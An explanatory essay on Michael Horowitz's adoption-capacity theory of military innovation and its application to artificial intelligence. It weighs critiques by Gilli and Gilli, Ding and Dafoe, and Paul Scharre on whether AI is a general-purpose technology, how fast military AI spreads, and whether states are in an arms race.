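# Michael Horowitz on artificial intelligence and the balance of power

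## Horowitz's 2010 theory of how military innovations spread

Michael C. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how new technology changes the strength of states. His 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, examines which countries would gain or lose power if artificial intelligence (AI) matters to military power. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Horowitz was less certain. He sees AI as closer to electricity than to a missile, and he argued that its effect depends on how easily other countries can copy it and on which armed forces can reorganize to use it. His reasoning comes from the theory in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which won three academic prizes.

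Horowitz directs Perry World House, an institute founded in 2016 to apply the university's research to global policy problems. He left in 2022 for the US Department of Defense, where he set up an office for emerging capabilities and rose to deputy assistant secretary. Perry World House (2024) announced his return as director that August. Horowitz (2024) recalled in a *Perry World House Q&A* that part of his Pentagon job was to speed up the department's adoption of AI, so he has practical experience with the problem he writes about.

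The balance of power is the distribution of strength among states, chiefly the strength to fight and win wars. New technology can shift it directly, on the battlefield, or slowly, through the economies that pay for armies. Horowitz uses "military innovation" to mean a major change in how an armed force organizes and fights, so a new machine alone does not qualify. Every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army innovated by being the first to work out how to combine them and project power quickly.

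Diffusion is the spread of a technology or innovation from its first user to others. Often a few risk-takers adopt early, most of the rest follow, and the stragglers come last. The first adopter has a first-mover advantage until others catch up, so the faster an innovation spreads, the less being first is worth. States often don't copy one another's military technology quickly, although Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, had suggested that they do. Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why they often don't.

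### The price of adopting

An armed force that wants to copy an innovation must spend money and go through upheaval. Horowitz calls the monetary requirement financial intensity, and judges it by the unit cost of the hardware and by whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Stealth technology is expensive and complex and has no civilian market, so few countries can imitate it. Railways also moved armies, but merchants' demand for freight transport helped build dense networks around the world, so no country could keep a lasting lead in them.

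The upheaval is harder to pin down. Organizational capital is an armed force's capacity to change itself. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), an article that applies the theory to terrorist groups, locates it in doctrine, education and training. Nobody can observe it directly, so he relies on three indicators:

- The breadth of the critical task, meaning what the organization believes it exists to do. A force that confuses its purpose with a favourite method has trouble when the method has to change. Horowitz's example is the US Army in Vietnam, whose emphasis on overwhelming firepower led it to search-and-destroy missions and body counts and made counterinsurgency harder to learn.
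- Spending on research and experiment, which he takes from budgets.
- Age. Older organizations have more layers that can veto a change, and more senior people who owe their standing to the old skills. For a state's armed forces Horowitz counts the years since the last change of regime or defeat in a major war.

He also estimates how much organizational capital an innovation demands by looking at the first mover, assuming that imitators will need roughly as much as it had. A state that tries to adopt the innovation should succeed if it has more money and organizational capital than the innovation requires.

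*Book Review*, in the Yale Review of International Studies, criticized the organizational half of this theory, and much of the criticism is fair. Horowitz never fully defines organizational capital. Age could have the opposite effect from the one he proposes, since some old institutions have lasted because they adapt well. It is also easy to reason in a circle, concluding that a navy had the capacity to adopt an innovation because it did adopt it. Horowitz recognized this danger and called for measures from the period just before an innovation appears, but this helps only to the extent that the indicators are good.

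### Who adopts and who gains

Expensive innovations favour rich states. Innovations that demand reorganization often disadvantage those same states, because their bureaucracies have grown rigid around methods that used to work. These innovations also spread slowly, so a state that masters one keeps its lead for longer. An innovation's financial and organizational demands can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

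| Money needed | Reorganization needed | Who adopts | Who gains | Case in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few, slowly | A rich state that can also change, for a long time | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states, and others as costs fall | The existing major powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Flexible organizations, rich or poor | Newcomers, at the expense of established powers | Suicide bombing |
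| Low | Low | Almost anyone, quickly | Nobody for long, though the strong lose some of their edge | None |

The bottom row has no case, so the prediction for an innovation that is both cheap and easy to absorb rests only on the theory's logic.

A state that cannot adopt an innovation, or would rather not, can counter it with something cheaper, form an alliance, or declare itself neutral. An alliance, whether with the innovator or against it, spares the state the expense of adoption but limits its freedom of action somewhat. An ally may also share the technology and know-how. These choices matter to the balance of power as much as adoption does, and they make the theory harder to test, because a state without the innovation may have failed to get it or may never have wanted it.

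### The aircraft carrier

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so it planned to use the carrier's aircraft as spotters for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies, which had less invested in the battleship, realized that the aircraft could attack on their own and that the carrier was really a mobile airfield. In Horowitz's terms, all three navies had the technology, but only the Japanese and American navies had the military innovation. Britain's critical task had narrowed to fighting with battleships, and its admirals had built their careers on doing so.

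Cost explains part of what followed. Carriers are so expensive that only wealthy and powerful countries buy them, and no commercial market brings the price down. But cost does not explain why the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, long after everyone knew what a carrier was for. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, China's navy had been working on carrier warfare for two decades and was only starting to become competent. The hard part is running the ship, launching and recovering aircraft, and coordinating all this with the rest of a fleet, and a country cannot buy that ability with the ship. Most states have not tried, and Horowitz found that they much preferred to counter the carrier with submarines and anti-ship missiles, as Albert Chavez notes in his review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* for Strategic Studies Quarterly.

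The carrier's inventor lost its lead to navies that reorganized, and the United States then kept its own lead for generations because reorganizing is hard. The case fits the theory well, but perhaps partly because of how Horowitz defines adoption. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that he counts adoption as successful only if a country has a supercarrier with a full escort group, a standard that hardly any country except the United States can meet. France operates the *Charles de Gaulle*, a smaller carrier that launches its aircraft by catapult, and it is odd to count that as a failure. It would be more accurate to measure adoption by degree, and by that measure the carrier has partly spread.

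### Nuclear weapons, battleships and suicide bombing

Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive but require little organizational change from an armed force, since even a crude bomb is very powerful. The theory therefore implies that they should widen the gap between the major powers and everyone else, and Horowitz argues that for a long time they did. Many states that could have built a bomb instead sided with the United States and accepted the obligations of an alliance. New states have since adopted nuclear weapons because the price has fallen, as information has spread and more scientists have gained nuclear experience, and because a state can pay over many years. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, is still an awkward case for the theory. Critics who think that threats drive adoption cite it as proof that a state that wants a weapon badly enough will find the money.

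The battlefleet of the early twentieth century, built around the all-big-gun dreadnought, falls in the middle on both scales. The dreadnought outclassed earlier battleships so thoroughly that it devalued Britain's large existing fleet. Germany had no large stock of old ships to rebuild or scrap, and was able to gain ground after a period of inferiority.

Suicide bombing differs from the other cases because the adopters are terrorist groups. Horowitz counts it as a military innovation because it changes how a group recruits, trains and plans. The hardware costs almost nothing (he cites a figure of $150 for a bomb), but the organizational demands are severe, since a group has to persuade members to kill themselves and then replace them. Older groups with long experience of other methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it. Al Qaeda, by contrast, was young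 and had no settled way of operating. Before it attacked two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, it sent people to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group whose bombings in the early 1980s had made the tactic famous.

### The test on 233 terrorist groups

Suicide attacks are the clearest test of the theory, because money is not a factor in adopting them and there are enough groups for statistical analysis. Horowitz started with a database of 823 terrorist groups and kept the 233 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. He found that older groups were less likely to have used suicide attacks. In his simplest estimate, the odds of adoption fell by about 6 percent for each additional year of age, and by about 5 percent once he controlled for motive, region and links to Al Qaeda.

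Nearly all of the effect comes from religious groups. Their probability of adopting was 50 to 60 percent in the first five years, 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. For non-religious groups, it never rose above 7.5 percent, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz suggests that religious networks passed on the know-how, so only groups inside them had a real choice. This is plausible, but it means that organizational capital alone predicts little about adoption for most groups in the sample.

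In 2014, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military innovation, reexamined the case of suicide bombing in *The spread of military innovations*. They concluded that, with a corrected research design, the case does not support Horowitz's theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015 in *Adoption Capacity and the Spread of Suicide Bombing*, and they answered him.

Gilli and Gilli first objected to using age as a measure at all. The business research Horowitz borrows from, above all Clayton Christensen's work on disruptive innovation, describes the troubles of large firms, not old ones. Horowitz called this "theoretically irrelevant" because he had drawn on a wider literature, especially Rebecca Henderson's study of the photolithography industry, and saw no reason to expect size to matter. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) pointed out that Henderson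 also discusses size, and that a footnote in Horowitz's own article had suggested that larger groups might be slower to adopt. In both their tests and his, size had either no effect or a positive one. This is probably the least damaging of their points, since a theorist may choose his own indicator if he measures it properly.

One problem is that Horowitz counted every group's age back from 2006, whether or not the group still existed, so his measure of age really records when a group was founded. Two groups that each collapsed within a year get ages of 23 and 1 if one formed in 1983 and the other in 2005. Another problem is that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the tactic was notorious and a war on terror was producing new militant groups. Those groups may have adopted it because their youth made them flexible, or they may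 have formed with suicide bombing already in mind.

Horowitz defended using the founding date, writing that his theory's core prediction is that groups founded before 1981, when the tactic had not yet been used, should adopt it less often than groups founded later. He also tried a new measure of age, controlled for a group's last year of activity and dropped the groups that had disappeared before 1987. The Gillis welcomed the new tests but replied that none of them can separate the effect of a group's flexibility from the effect of the period in which it was active. A group active from 1987 to 1997 could watch the Tamil Tigers and Hamas use the tactic, while one active from 1977 to 1987 had few examples to imitate. They are right. The correlation is real, but exposure and fashion explain it at least as well as bureaucratic rigidity does.

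Their remaining objection is to Horowitz's assumption that every terrorist group has an interest in a deadlier tactic because every such group faces extinction. This assumption led him to attribute every case of non-adoption to incapacity. The Gillis proposed that groups turn to suicide attacks when ordinary ones stop working against a well-equipped enemy. As a proxy for the enemy's equipment, they used the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in its army. When they controlled for this number, the key variable in Horowitz's theory was not significant at the 5 percent level in 7 of their 9 models.

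Horowitz objected to the proxy, saying that most suicide attacks hit static targets such as bases and police stations, and that the vehicle data stop in 2001, before the tactic's most prominent decade. The Gillis granted that the measure is imperfect. They said they had left out later years deliberately, because several countries raised military spending in response to suicide terrorism, and noted that about three quarters of suicide attacks strike security or political targets, which tend to be well protected. The 7 models are weak evidence for either side, because with only 41 adopters, a missing effect may just mean too little data. The Gillis themselves say only that the evidence is "at best insufficient" to support the theory and may contradict it.

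The damage is smaller for states, but not zero. The dating problem mostly disappears, because defeat or a change of regime resets an army's age, so two armies in the same year can have very different ages. The problem of motive gets worse, because Horowitz ignored it on the grounds that terrorist groups cannot hide or turn neutral, and states can do both. South Korea, for example, gave up a nuclear programme once it had American protection, and that decision isn't evidence of what it could or couldn't have built. The relevant evidence would be a state that plainly wanted an innovation, could pay for it and still failed to adopt it. The Soviet carrier programme comes closest to that.

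Gilli and Gilli accept that organizations matter. They praise the book's work on battleships, naval aviation and nuclear weapons, and they report finding, in a separate study that draws on Horowitz, that organizational difficulties hold back the spread of drone warfare. The mechanism therefore has support beyond Horowitz's own cases, even if his attempt to measure it across 233 groups did not succeed. Applying the theory to AI is a further step, as Horowitz acknowledged in 2018, because he had built it for mature military innovations and no armed force had yet used AI in a way that he would count as one.

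## AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon

Before Horowitz could apply his theory to AI, he had to decide what kind of technology it is. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* he wrote that AI has far more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with any weapon. He calls technologies of this sort enabling, or general-purpose. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already made the comparison with electricity popular, and Horowitz used it to draw a conclusion about military power. His reasoning has three premises:

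1. Technologies differ in their basic purpose. Munitions do damage, railways and bicycles carry things, and telephones connect people. An enabling technology has no single purpose of its own and goes into many other technologies.
2. AI has no single purpose. Software that quickly recognizes what is in an image can tag holiday photographs or search the video from a military drone.
3. A technology like this affects military power through everything that people build with it, and through the economy that pays for the armed forces.

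AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, so nobody can count a country's AI as they would count its missiles. Horowitz adds that rivals will tend to assume the worst about each other, because AI progress is much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier.

The claim that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon is about the technology as a whole, so weapons can still contain AI. Horowitz's example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone that a pilot flies remotely. If an algorithm flew it instead, the aircraft would look the same and carry the same missiles.

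Horowitz expects AI to do three kinds of military work. It can direct machines, such as a swarm of small drones that has to adapt when the enemy shoots some down. It can interpret information, as in Project Maven, a US programme to automate the analysis of drone video. It can also help with command and control, for example in a battle-management system that makes forecasts from large amounts of data and advises a commander or acts by itself. These jobs have so little in common that an armed force could easily be good at one and bad at another.

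### Why the theory needed adapting

None of this yet amounted to a military innovation in Horowitz's sense. In 2018 he thought AI had not even reached the stage of the tank's first use in the First World War, let alone that of blitzkrieg, the German method of combining tanks with aircraft and radios that defeated France in 1940. AI might make several military innovations possible, but he could not yet say which.

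Adoption-capacity theory is hard to apply to a general-purpose technology like AI, which in 2018 had no single price and no first user to measure. Horowitz therefore used the theory to ask how AI might change warfare, which armed forces could use it, and how fast it would spread. The same technology can affect warfare in different ways. The machine gun helped attackers when only they had it, but when both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped create the trench stalemate of the First World War.

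The adaptation is reasonable, but it removes much of the theory's predictive power. Horowitz offers scenarios, and which one comes true depends on facts about AI that nobody knew when he wrote.

### What counts as a general-purpose technology

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, two political scientists who were then at Oxford, made the main objection to this way of arguing. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, wrote that scholars of war routinely compare AI with electricity, but that the comparison is "gestured at but not seriously examined". The complaint fits Horowitz's article, which spends a few paragraphs on the comparison and doesn't discuss what electricity did to armed forces. Ding and Dafoe set out to fill the gap, and they started with a definition. Economists largely agree on three criteria:

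- **Continual improvement.** The technology supports a long programme of refinements and adaptations.
- **Pervasiveness.** It has many different uses, in many sectors. A screw is in nearly everything, but it always does the same job, so it fails.
- **Complementarities.** Most of the benefit comes from changes in the technologies around it. A factory owner who merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which also required better machine tools.

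The table applies these criteria to four technologies, following Ding and Dafoe's judgements. A dash means that they give no verdict.

| Technology | Continual improvement | Pervasiveness | Complementarities | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submarine | Limited | No | Some | No |
| Aircraft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear fission | – | No | – | No |

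No economic historian seems to dispute that electricity is a general-purpose technology. Some scholars also count aircraft, and Ding and Dafoe admit that the boundary is fuzzy, but they cite a survey of published lists in which aircraft never appear. They rule out nuclear fission because they consider its military uses limited to nuclear weapons. That overlooks the reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers, but even counting those, fission has few military uses.

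Ding later suggested a quicker test in an interview with the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2024), a Washington research organization. He said that AI will transform the electric vehicle industry, but advances in electric vehicles are not transforming AI. By this test and the three criteria, AI belongs with electricity. The combustion engine, Horowitz's other comparison, is a less clear case because it is used almost entirely to move things.

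### What electricity did to armed forces

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology affects military power broadly, through many modest applications. Some of these effects are indirect, because the technology also makes the factories that supply the armed forces more productive. The effects come late, because people first have to learn new skills and reorganize. Countries whose armed forces can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology benefit most.

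Ding and Dafoe tested this on the electrification of armed forces from the mid-nineteenth century to the First World War, with some later evidence. Contemporaries expected electric weapons. An 1896 forecast predicted that rays of destruction would revolutionize war, and a magazine predicted in 1911 that guns would become as obsolete as the bow and arrow. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical control of guns. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". They also point out that the dreadnought, one of the cases in Horowitz's book, depended on electrical communications and range finders, which let one control centre aim all the heavy guns at long range.

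The indirect effect was large too. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent by 1919. Electrification made mass production possible, and in the Second World War American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

For the delay, Ding and Dafoe traced two applications, each in a service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late.

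| Application | Related advance | First in service | First wartime use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Royal Navy, 1914 |
| Radio in air forces | The same | 1916–18 | First World War, very ineffective | Germany, 1938 |
| Electric firing in navies | AC induction motor, 1886 | Royal Navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battlefleet, by 1914 |
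| Electric firing in armies | The same | American miniguns, 1950s | Vietnam, 1960s | Vietnam, 1960s |

The table supports the general point that adoption took decades, but the exact lags are less meaningful than they seem. The Royal Navy was firing guns electrically more than ten years before the motor that supposedly made this possible. Air forces look slow to adopt radio partly because there were hardly any military aircraft for the first twenty years after Hertz's experiment. The US Navy is a clearer example of slow adoption. It could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it because senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority aboard ship, which is the kind of resistance Horowitz's theory would predict.

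### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe compared Britain and Russia to find out who gained from electrification. Britain had a strong electrical industry, and in the First World War its armed forces had effective radio and electric fire control. Russia was a great power and seemed to be growing stronger, but its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia depended on foreign suppliers for critical components and could not make them when the war cut off imports.

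The consequences were clearest at Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans destroyed a Russian army and took 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies there had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans knew the Russian army's marching orders.

The Russian armed forces paid for electrical research, trained scientists and subsidized domestic firms. Their electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to learn about them, and Russian forces jammed Japanese radio in 1904. The military could build expertise in a few areas, but without a civilian electrical industry it couldn't electrify the armed forces as a whole.

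Russia might simply have been poor or badly organized, so Ding and Dafoe used the submarine as a control. It arrived in the same period and also disrupted naval warfare, but it was not general-purpose. Russia nearly kept up in submarines. *Engines of power*, the journal version (Ding and Dafoe 2023), reports that Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first submarine that could lay mines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels, and one class of Russian submarines sank 8. A submarine fleet needed only a small group of specialists, which Russia could train despite its weak shipbuilding industry.

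This is a clever design, but it doesn't isolate the cause well enough. It compares the army's defeat at Tannenberg with the navy's submarines, and the Russian army may just have been worse run. Sending orders that the enemy can read is also a failure of training, which Horowitz would attribute to low organizational capital. Ding and Dafoe also have some evidence from the navy, whose reliance on German radio equipment hampered it against Japan in 1904 and 1905. But they acknowledge that a single case can give a theory only limited support.

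### Does commercial technology level power?

Ding and Dafoe dispute the common argument that general-purpose technologies narrow the gaps between armed forces because private firms develop them and fixed costs are fairly low, which lets latecomers catch up quickly. They reply that this confuses acquiring a technology with using it throughout an armed force. To electrify, for example, an army needs electricians in every branch as well as dynamos, and it must compete with civilian industry to hire them. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills. The army also had to give up its preference for direct current in coastal forts, because civilian utilities had moved to alternating current and a separate system was expensive to maintain.

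A commercial technology can favour countries that are already strong if they also have the best civilian industry. This is a good argument against expecting such technology to make countries more equal in power by default. The gap between military and civilian pay is also a familiar problem for any armed force that wants to hire AI engineers.

Ding and Dafoe name Horowitz among the scholars who link commercial technology to levelling. In a note to the preprint, they add that this is only one of the scenarios in his "careful assessment". They credit him with recognizing that levelling might not happen if the most important military uses come from purely military research, or if computing costs exclude all but the richest countries. Horowitz also wrote in the 2018 article that countries with advanced technology companies could get AI capabilities sooner, which is close to Ding and Dafoe's own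 view.

Horowitz made a stronger claim in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, where he wrote that AI's general-purpose character "will limit first-mover advantages in most AI application areas". This claim is more vulnerable to the objection because it treats generality itself as a reason to expect leads to shrink. Both sides could still be right. Russia's mine experts gained little from being first with electricity, while Britain gained a great deal from having a deep industry. AI might likewise bring little lasting advantage from being first and a large one from having many engineers.

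### Will the full effect wait until the 2050s?

American manufacturing took about four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb to get the full benefit of electricity. Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s, when there were breakthroughs in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. If AI follows the same timeline, they write, its full benefit could take until around the 2050s to arrive. They criticize Horowitz and other writers for expecting substantial effects within ten to twenty years. Horowitz claimed only that narrow applications were the kind of AI most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades, not that the transformation would be finished by then.

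The 2050s are probably too late for substantial effects, even if AI takes as long as electricity did. The Royal Navy had radio in widespread use 26 years after Hertz's demonstration, and British radio intelligence later played a major part in defeating German submarines in the First World War. Twenty-six years from the early 2010s is the late 2030s, when Horowitz's two decades also end. But some of the most important military uses of electricity, including radar, came only around the Second World War. A long gap between substantial and full effects would fit both accounts.

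AI has also improved extremely fast since Ding and Dafoe wrote. This alone does not refute them, because they warned against mistaking rapid progress in a technology for rapid adoption by armed forces. Evidence about adoption is more relevant, and it is mixed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of its first mass-market release, while personal computers reached 20 percent in three years. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes their caution that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology, and that a computer cost far more. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that transformative effects will take decades, though *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their work, observes that most people would have considered this fast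 before ChatGPT.

A better reason to expect a shorter delay is that AI can help with its own adoption, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory or train an electrician. AI can write much of the software that connects it to older systems and can help teach people to use it, which should speed up the complementary changes that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. It will help less with officers who resist a change because it threatens their authority, so armed forces may well lag behind the civilian economy.

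### Narrow and general AI

Horowitz limited the 2018 article to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one specific task, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He distinguished this from "transformative AI", which can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and from a superintelligent form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He set these more general kinds aside because experts disagreed about whether they were near or centuries away. In one survey he cited, only half of AI researchers expected a system that could write a best-selling book by 2049.

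That limit is now outdated. The leading models of 2026 are general, and the same model can write software, interpret images and draft a plan. They fall somewhere in the middle of Horowitz's scale, a range his article mentions but does not examine.

Horowitz still focuses on the use of AI for specific tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) defines AI as tasks done by machines that people once believed required human intelligence. He notes that what counts as AI keeps changing. People thought a computer that could win at checkers would be intelligent, then chess, then Go, but each time they redefined the achievement as mere programming. Because of this "AI effect", he prefers to analyse use cases, meaning algorithms built to complete a specific task. AGI is defined even less consistently. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*,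 finds definitions that range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life.

Horowitz also gave a practical reason on Texas National Security Review's podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*. He still considers AI a general-purpose technology and said it could be in every military system within a decade. But he said a chatbot trained on the internet won't help anyone detect a Russian missile launch faster, because that job needs specialized data.

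This advice is sensible for judging a particular system, but the 2026 article excludes part of what the best models can do now if Horowitz's definition of AGI is taken literally. The article describes AGI as AI that can follow broad, nonspecific instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms to solve new problems. A current model already does some of that when it takes a loosely worded request and writes the programs to carry it out.

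Horowitz's claim that AI is an enabler rather than a weapon rests mainly on the premise that AI has many uses, and general models strengthen that premise. In 2018, AI techniques had many uses, but engineers had to build a separate system for each job. Now a single model has many uses before anyone adapts it.

The comparison with electricity is weaker for general models, which can plan a task and carry out much of it, whereas electricity only powers a machine. In that respect, a general model is more like additional staff than a power supply. The contrast with weapons is also less sharp, because a model that could break into an enemy's networks on request would, unlike an electric generator, be usable as a weapon with almost no modification. Horowitz's classification of AI as a general-purpose technology still holds overall, but it is a less reliable basis for expecting AI's military effects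 to arrive as slowly or as indirectly as electricity's did.

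## How long a lead in military AI lasts

The value of being first with military AI depends on how long rivals take to copy it. In adoption-capacity theory, that time depends partly on financial intensity, which covers a technology's unit cost and whether its origins are commercial or military. Both are harder to establish for AI than for a ship.

AI costs much less to copy than to create. A developer trains an algorithm by running large amounts of data through costly chips, and more complex algorithms need more chips. The trained algorithm is software that anyone with a copy can run. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz notes that running a trained algorithm takes far less computing power than training it. He therefore counts the computing power for training as the hardware in AI's unit cost.

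The price of computing power determines which countries can build their own AI. If chips keep getting cheaper, countries with advanced technology companies can soon do so. If computing power stays too expensive for companies in most countries, AI will spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, and the innovator will keep its lead for longer.

The gap between the high cost of training a model and the low cost of using it is narrower in 2026. The best models now work on a task for hours, often with many copies running together, and each copy needs chips for as long as it runs. A country that stole such a model would still need data centres to use it on a large scale.

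### The two scenarios

Horowitz did not know in 2018 whether the most important military uses of AI would be based on civilian technology, so he described what would happen in either case.

| | Dual-use AI | Militarily exclusive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where advances come from | Companies and universities | Research with only military application |
| How rivals get it | Buying it, or copying products and published work | Stealing it, or imitating what they can observe |
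| Speed of diffusion | Fast | Slow |
| First-mover advantage | Short | Long |
| Who gains | Middle powers and other fast followers | Leading powers that can reorganize |
| Historical parallel | Railways | Stealth aircraft |

Commerce spreads a technology because companies sell it abroad and competitors imitate whatever makes money. Railways spread this way until no army could keep a lead in them. AI also spreads through publication. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building AI, to the public in 2015. Some researchers publish their work to help others avoid dangerous failures, and this makes their algorithms easier to copy. Horowitz thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or follow closely. He thought this competition more closely resembled the many-sided rivalry over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century than the space race,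 which two governments ran for national purposes.

Middle powers such as Australia and Canada have plenty of capital but struggle to recruit soldiers, so they have a strong reason to buy machines that replace people. Advanced armed forces have bought fewer, better weapons since the Second World War, but numbers might come to matter more. If everyone's AI is about equally good, a country can only get ahead by having more of it, and swarms of cheap drones could threaten a small fleet of expensive aircraft.

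The war in Ukraine supports this part of the scenario. In Jordan Schneider's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, said that an average Ukrainian pilot of an explosive drone hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, and an elite one up to 75 percent. When software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, he said, a pilot with about half an hour of training hits more than 80 percent of the time. The last figure may be too high, because it describes systems whose makers Joshi had been following. Horowitz, who took part in the same interview, calls this broader trend "precise mass", meaning that almost any armed force can now strike accurately, cheaply and in large numbers.

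Other military uses of AI may have no civilian version to copy. Battle-management software would coordinate a whole military operation at machine speed, and the closest commercial equivalent Horowitz could think of was an AI that runs an entire factory. Even image recognition, which has obvious civilian uses, needs protection against jamming, hacking and deception before an army can rely on it. Some military systems also depend on classified information and on parts that aren't on the market.

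In the exclusive scenario, the gains stay mostly among the United States, China and Russia, but can still shift from one to another. Horowitz's example is that China could gain power in the Asia-Pacific if its military developed battle-management algorithms sooner than the United States or was more willing to use them. He did not expect exclusive AI to be as hard to copy as stealth, which he considered an outlier among military technologies of the last few hundred years.

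### Racing without an arms race

Horowitz expects governments to feel pressure to race whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, they will fear that a rival will gain a lead they cannot close. If it spreads quickly, they will have to hurry just to keep up.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), agrees that the competition is real but denies that it is an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two rivals of similar strength each increase military spending abnormally fast in response to the other. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 percent. Scharre cited an estimate that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of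 its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent.

These figures measure the size of spending, while Wallace's definition concerns its growth. They still support Scharre, because something that takes up 1 percent of a budget can hardly raise the whole budget by 10 percent a year. The label would fit better if applied only to AI spending, which can grow very fast from a small base.

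Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Horowitz used the same term in 2018, so the two largely agree here. Scharre's more important contribution is to separate two dangers. Armed forces might automate more and more decisions to match each other's speed, until people can no longer control the fighting. They might also field systems before testing them properly. His example of the second danger is the V-22, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet a schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem then caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000.

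Belief in a race can affect policy whether or not the race is real. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and used it to call for removing barriers to innovation.

### What would prove the theory wrong

The two scenarios cover almost any outcome, because researchers can explain a short lead by calling the technology dual-use and a long one by calling it exclusively military. The theory is testable only if they establish the cost and origin of a military application before they see how fast it spreads.

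It would then rule out one country keeping a long lead in cheap, commercially based AI that others want and have the organizational capital to use. It would also rule out many countries quickly copying an expensive system that came out of secret military research. A fair test would compare how long rivals take to match the leader in two applications, one with a civilian counterpart and one without, that disrupt an armed force about equally. Drone-video analysis has a civilian counterpart and battle management may not, but battle management also requires more reorganization, so a longer delay there could come from the reorganization or from the lack of a civilian counterpart.

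Horowitz's two indicators can conflict. The leading AI models are commercial, which implies fast diffusion, but they are also extremely expensive to train, which implies slow diffusion. Horowitz wrote that commercial technology spreads relatively faster even when it needs a lot of hardware, but also that high computing costs could help the rich get richer. He did not say how to weigh one against the other, which anyone forecasting the spread of today's models would need to know.

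### Why weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that scholars have greatly underestimated how hard it is to copy a modern weapon. They name Horowitz among those scholars, quoting his warning that closer ties to commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each one can interfere with others. The knowledge of how to make them work together is largely tacit, so a spy cannot get it from stolen blueprints.

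They compared two attempts at imitation. Imperial Germany quickly closed the gap with Britain's dreadnought battleships, although conditions were unfavourable. China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter, despite the help of cyber espionage and a globalized economy. Two cases can't establish a general law, but these results are the opposite of what one would expect if better communications made copying easy.

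Software is part of the difficulty. The F-35 fighter runs on 5.6 million lines of code. In War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, the Gillis give 5.9 defects per thousand lines as an example of a fairly small error rate. At that rate, the F-35 would have about 33,000 defects to find and fix.

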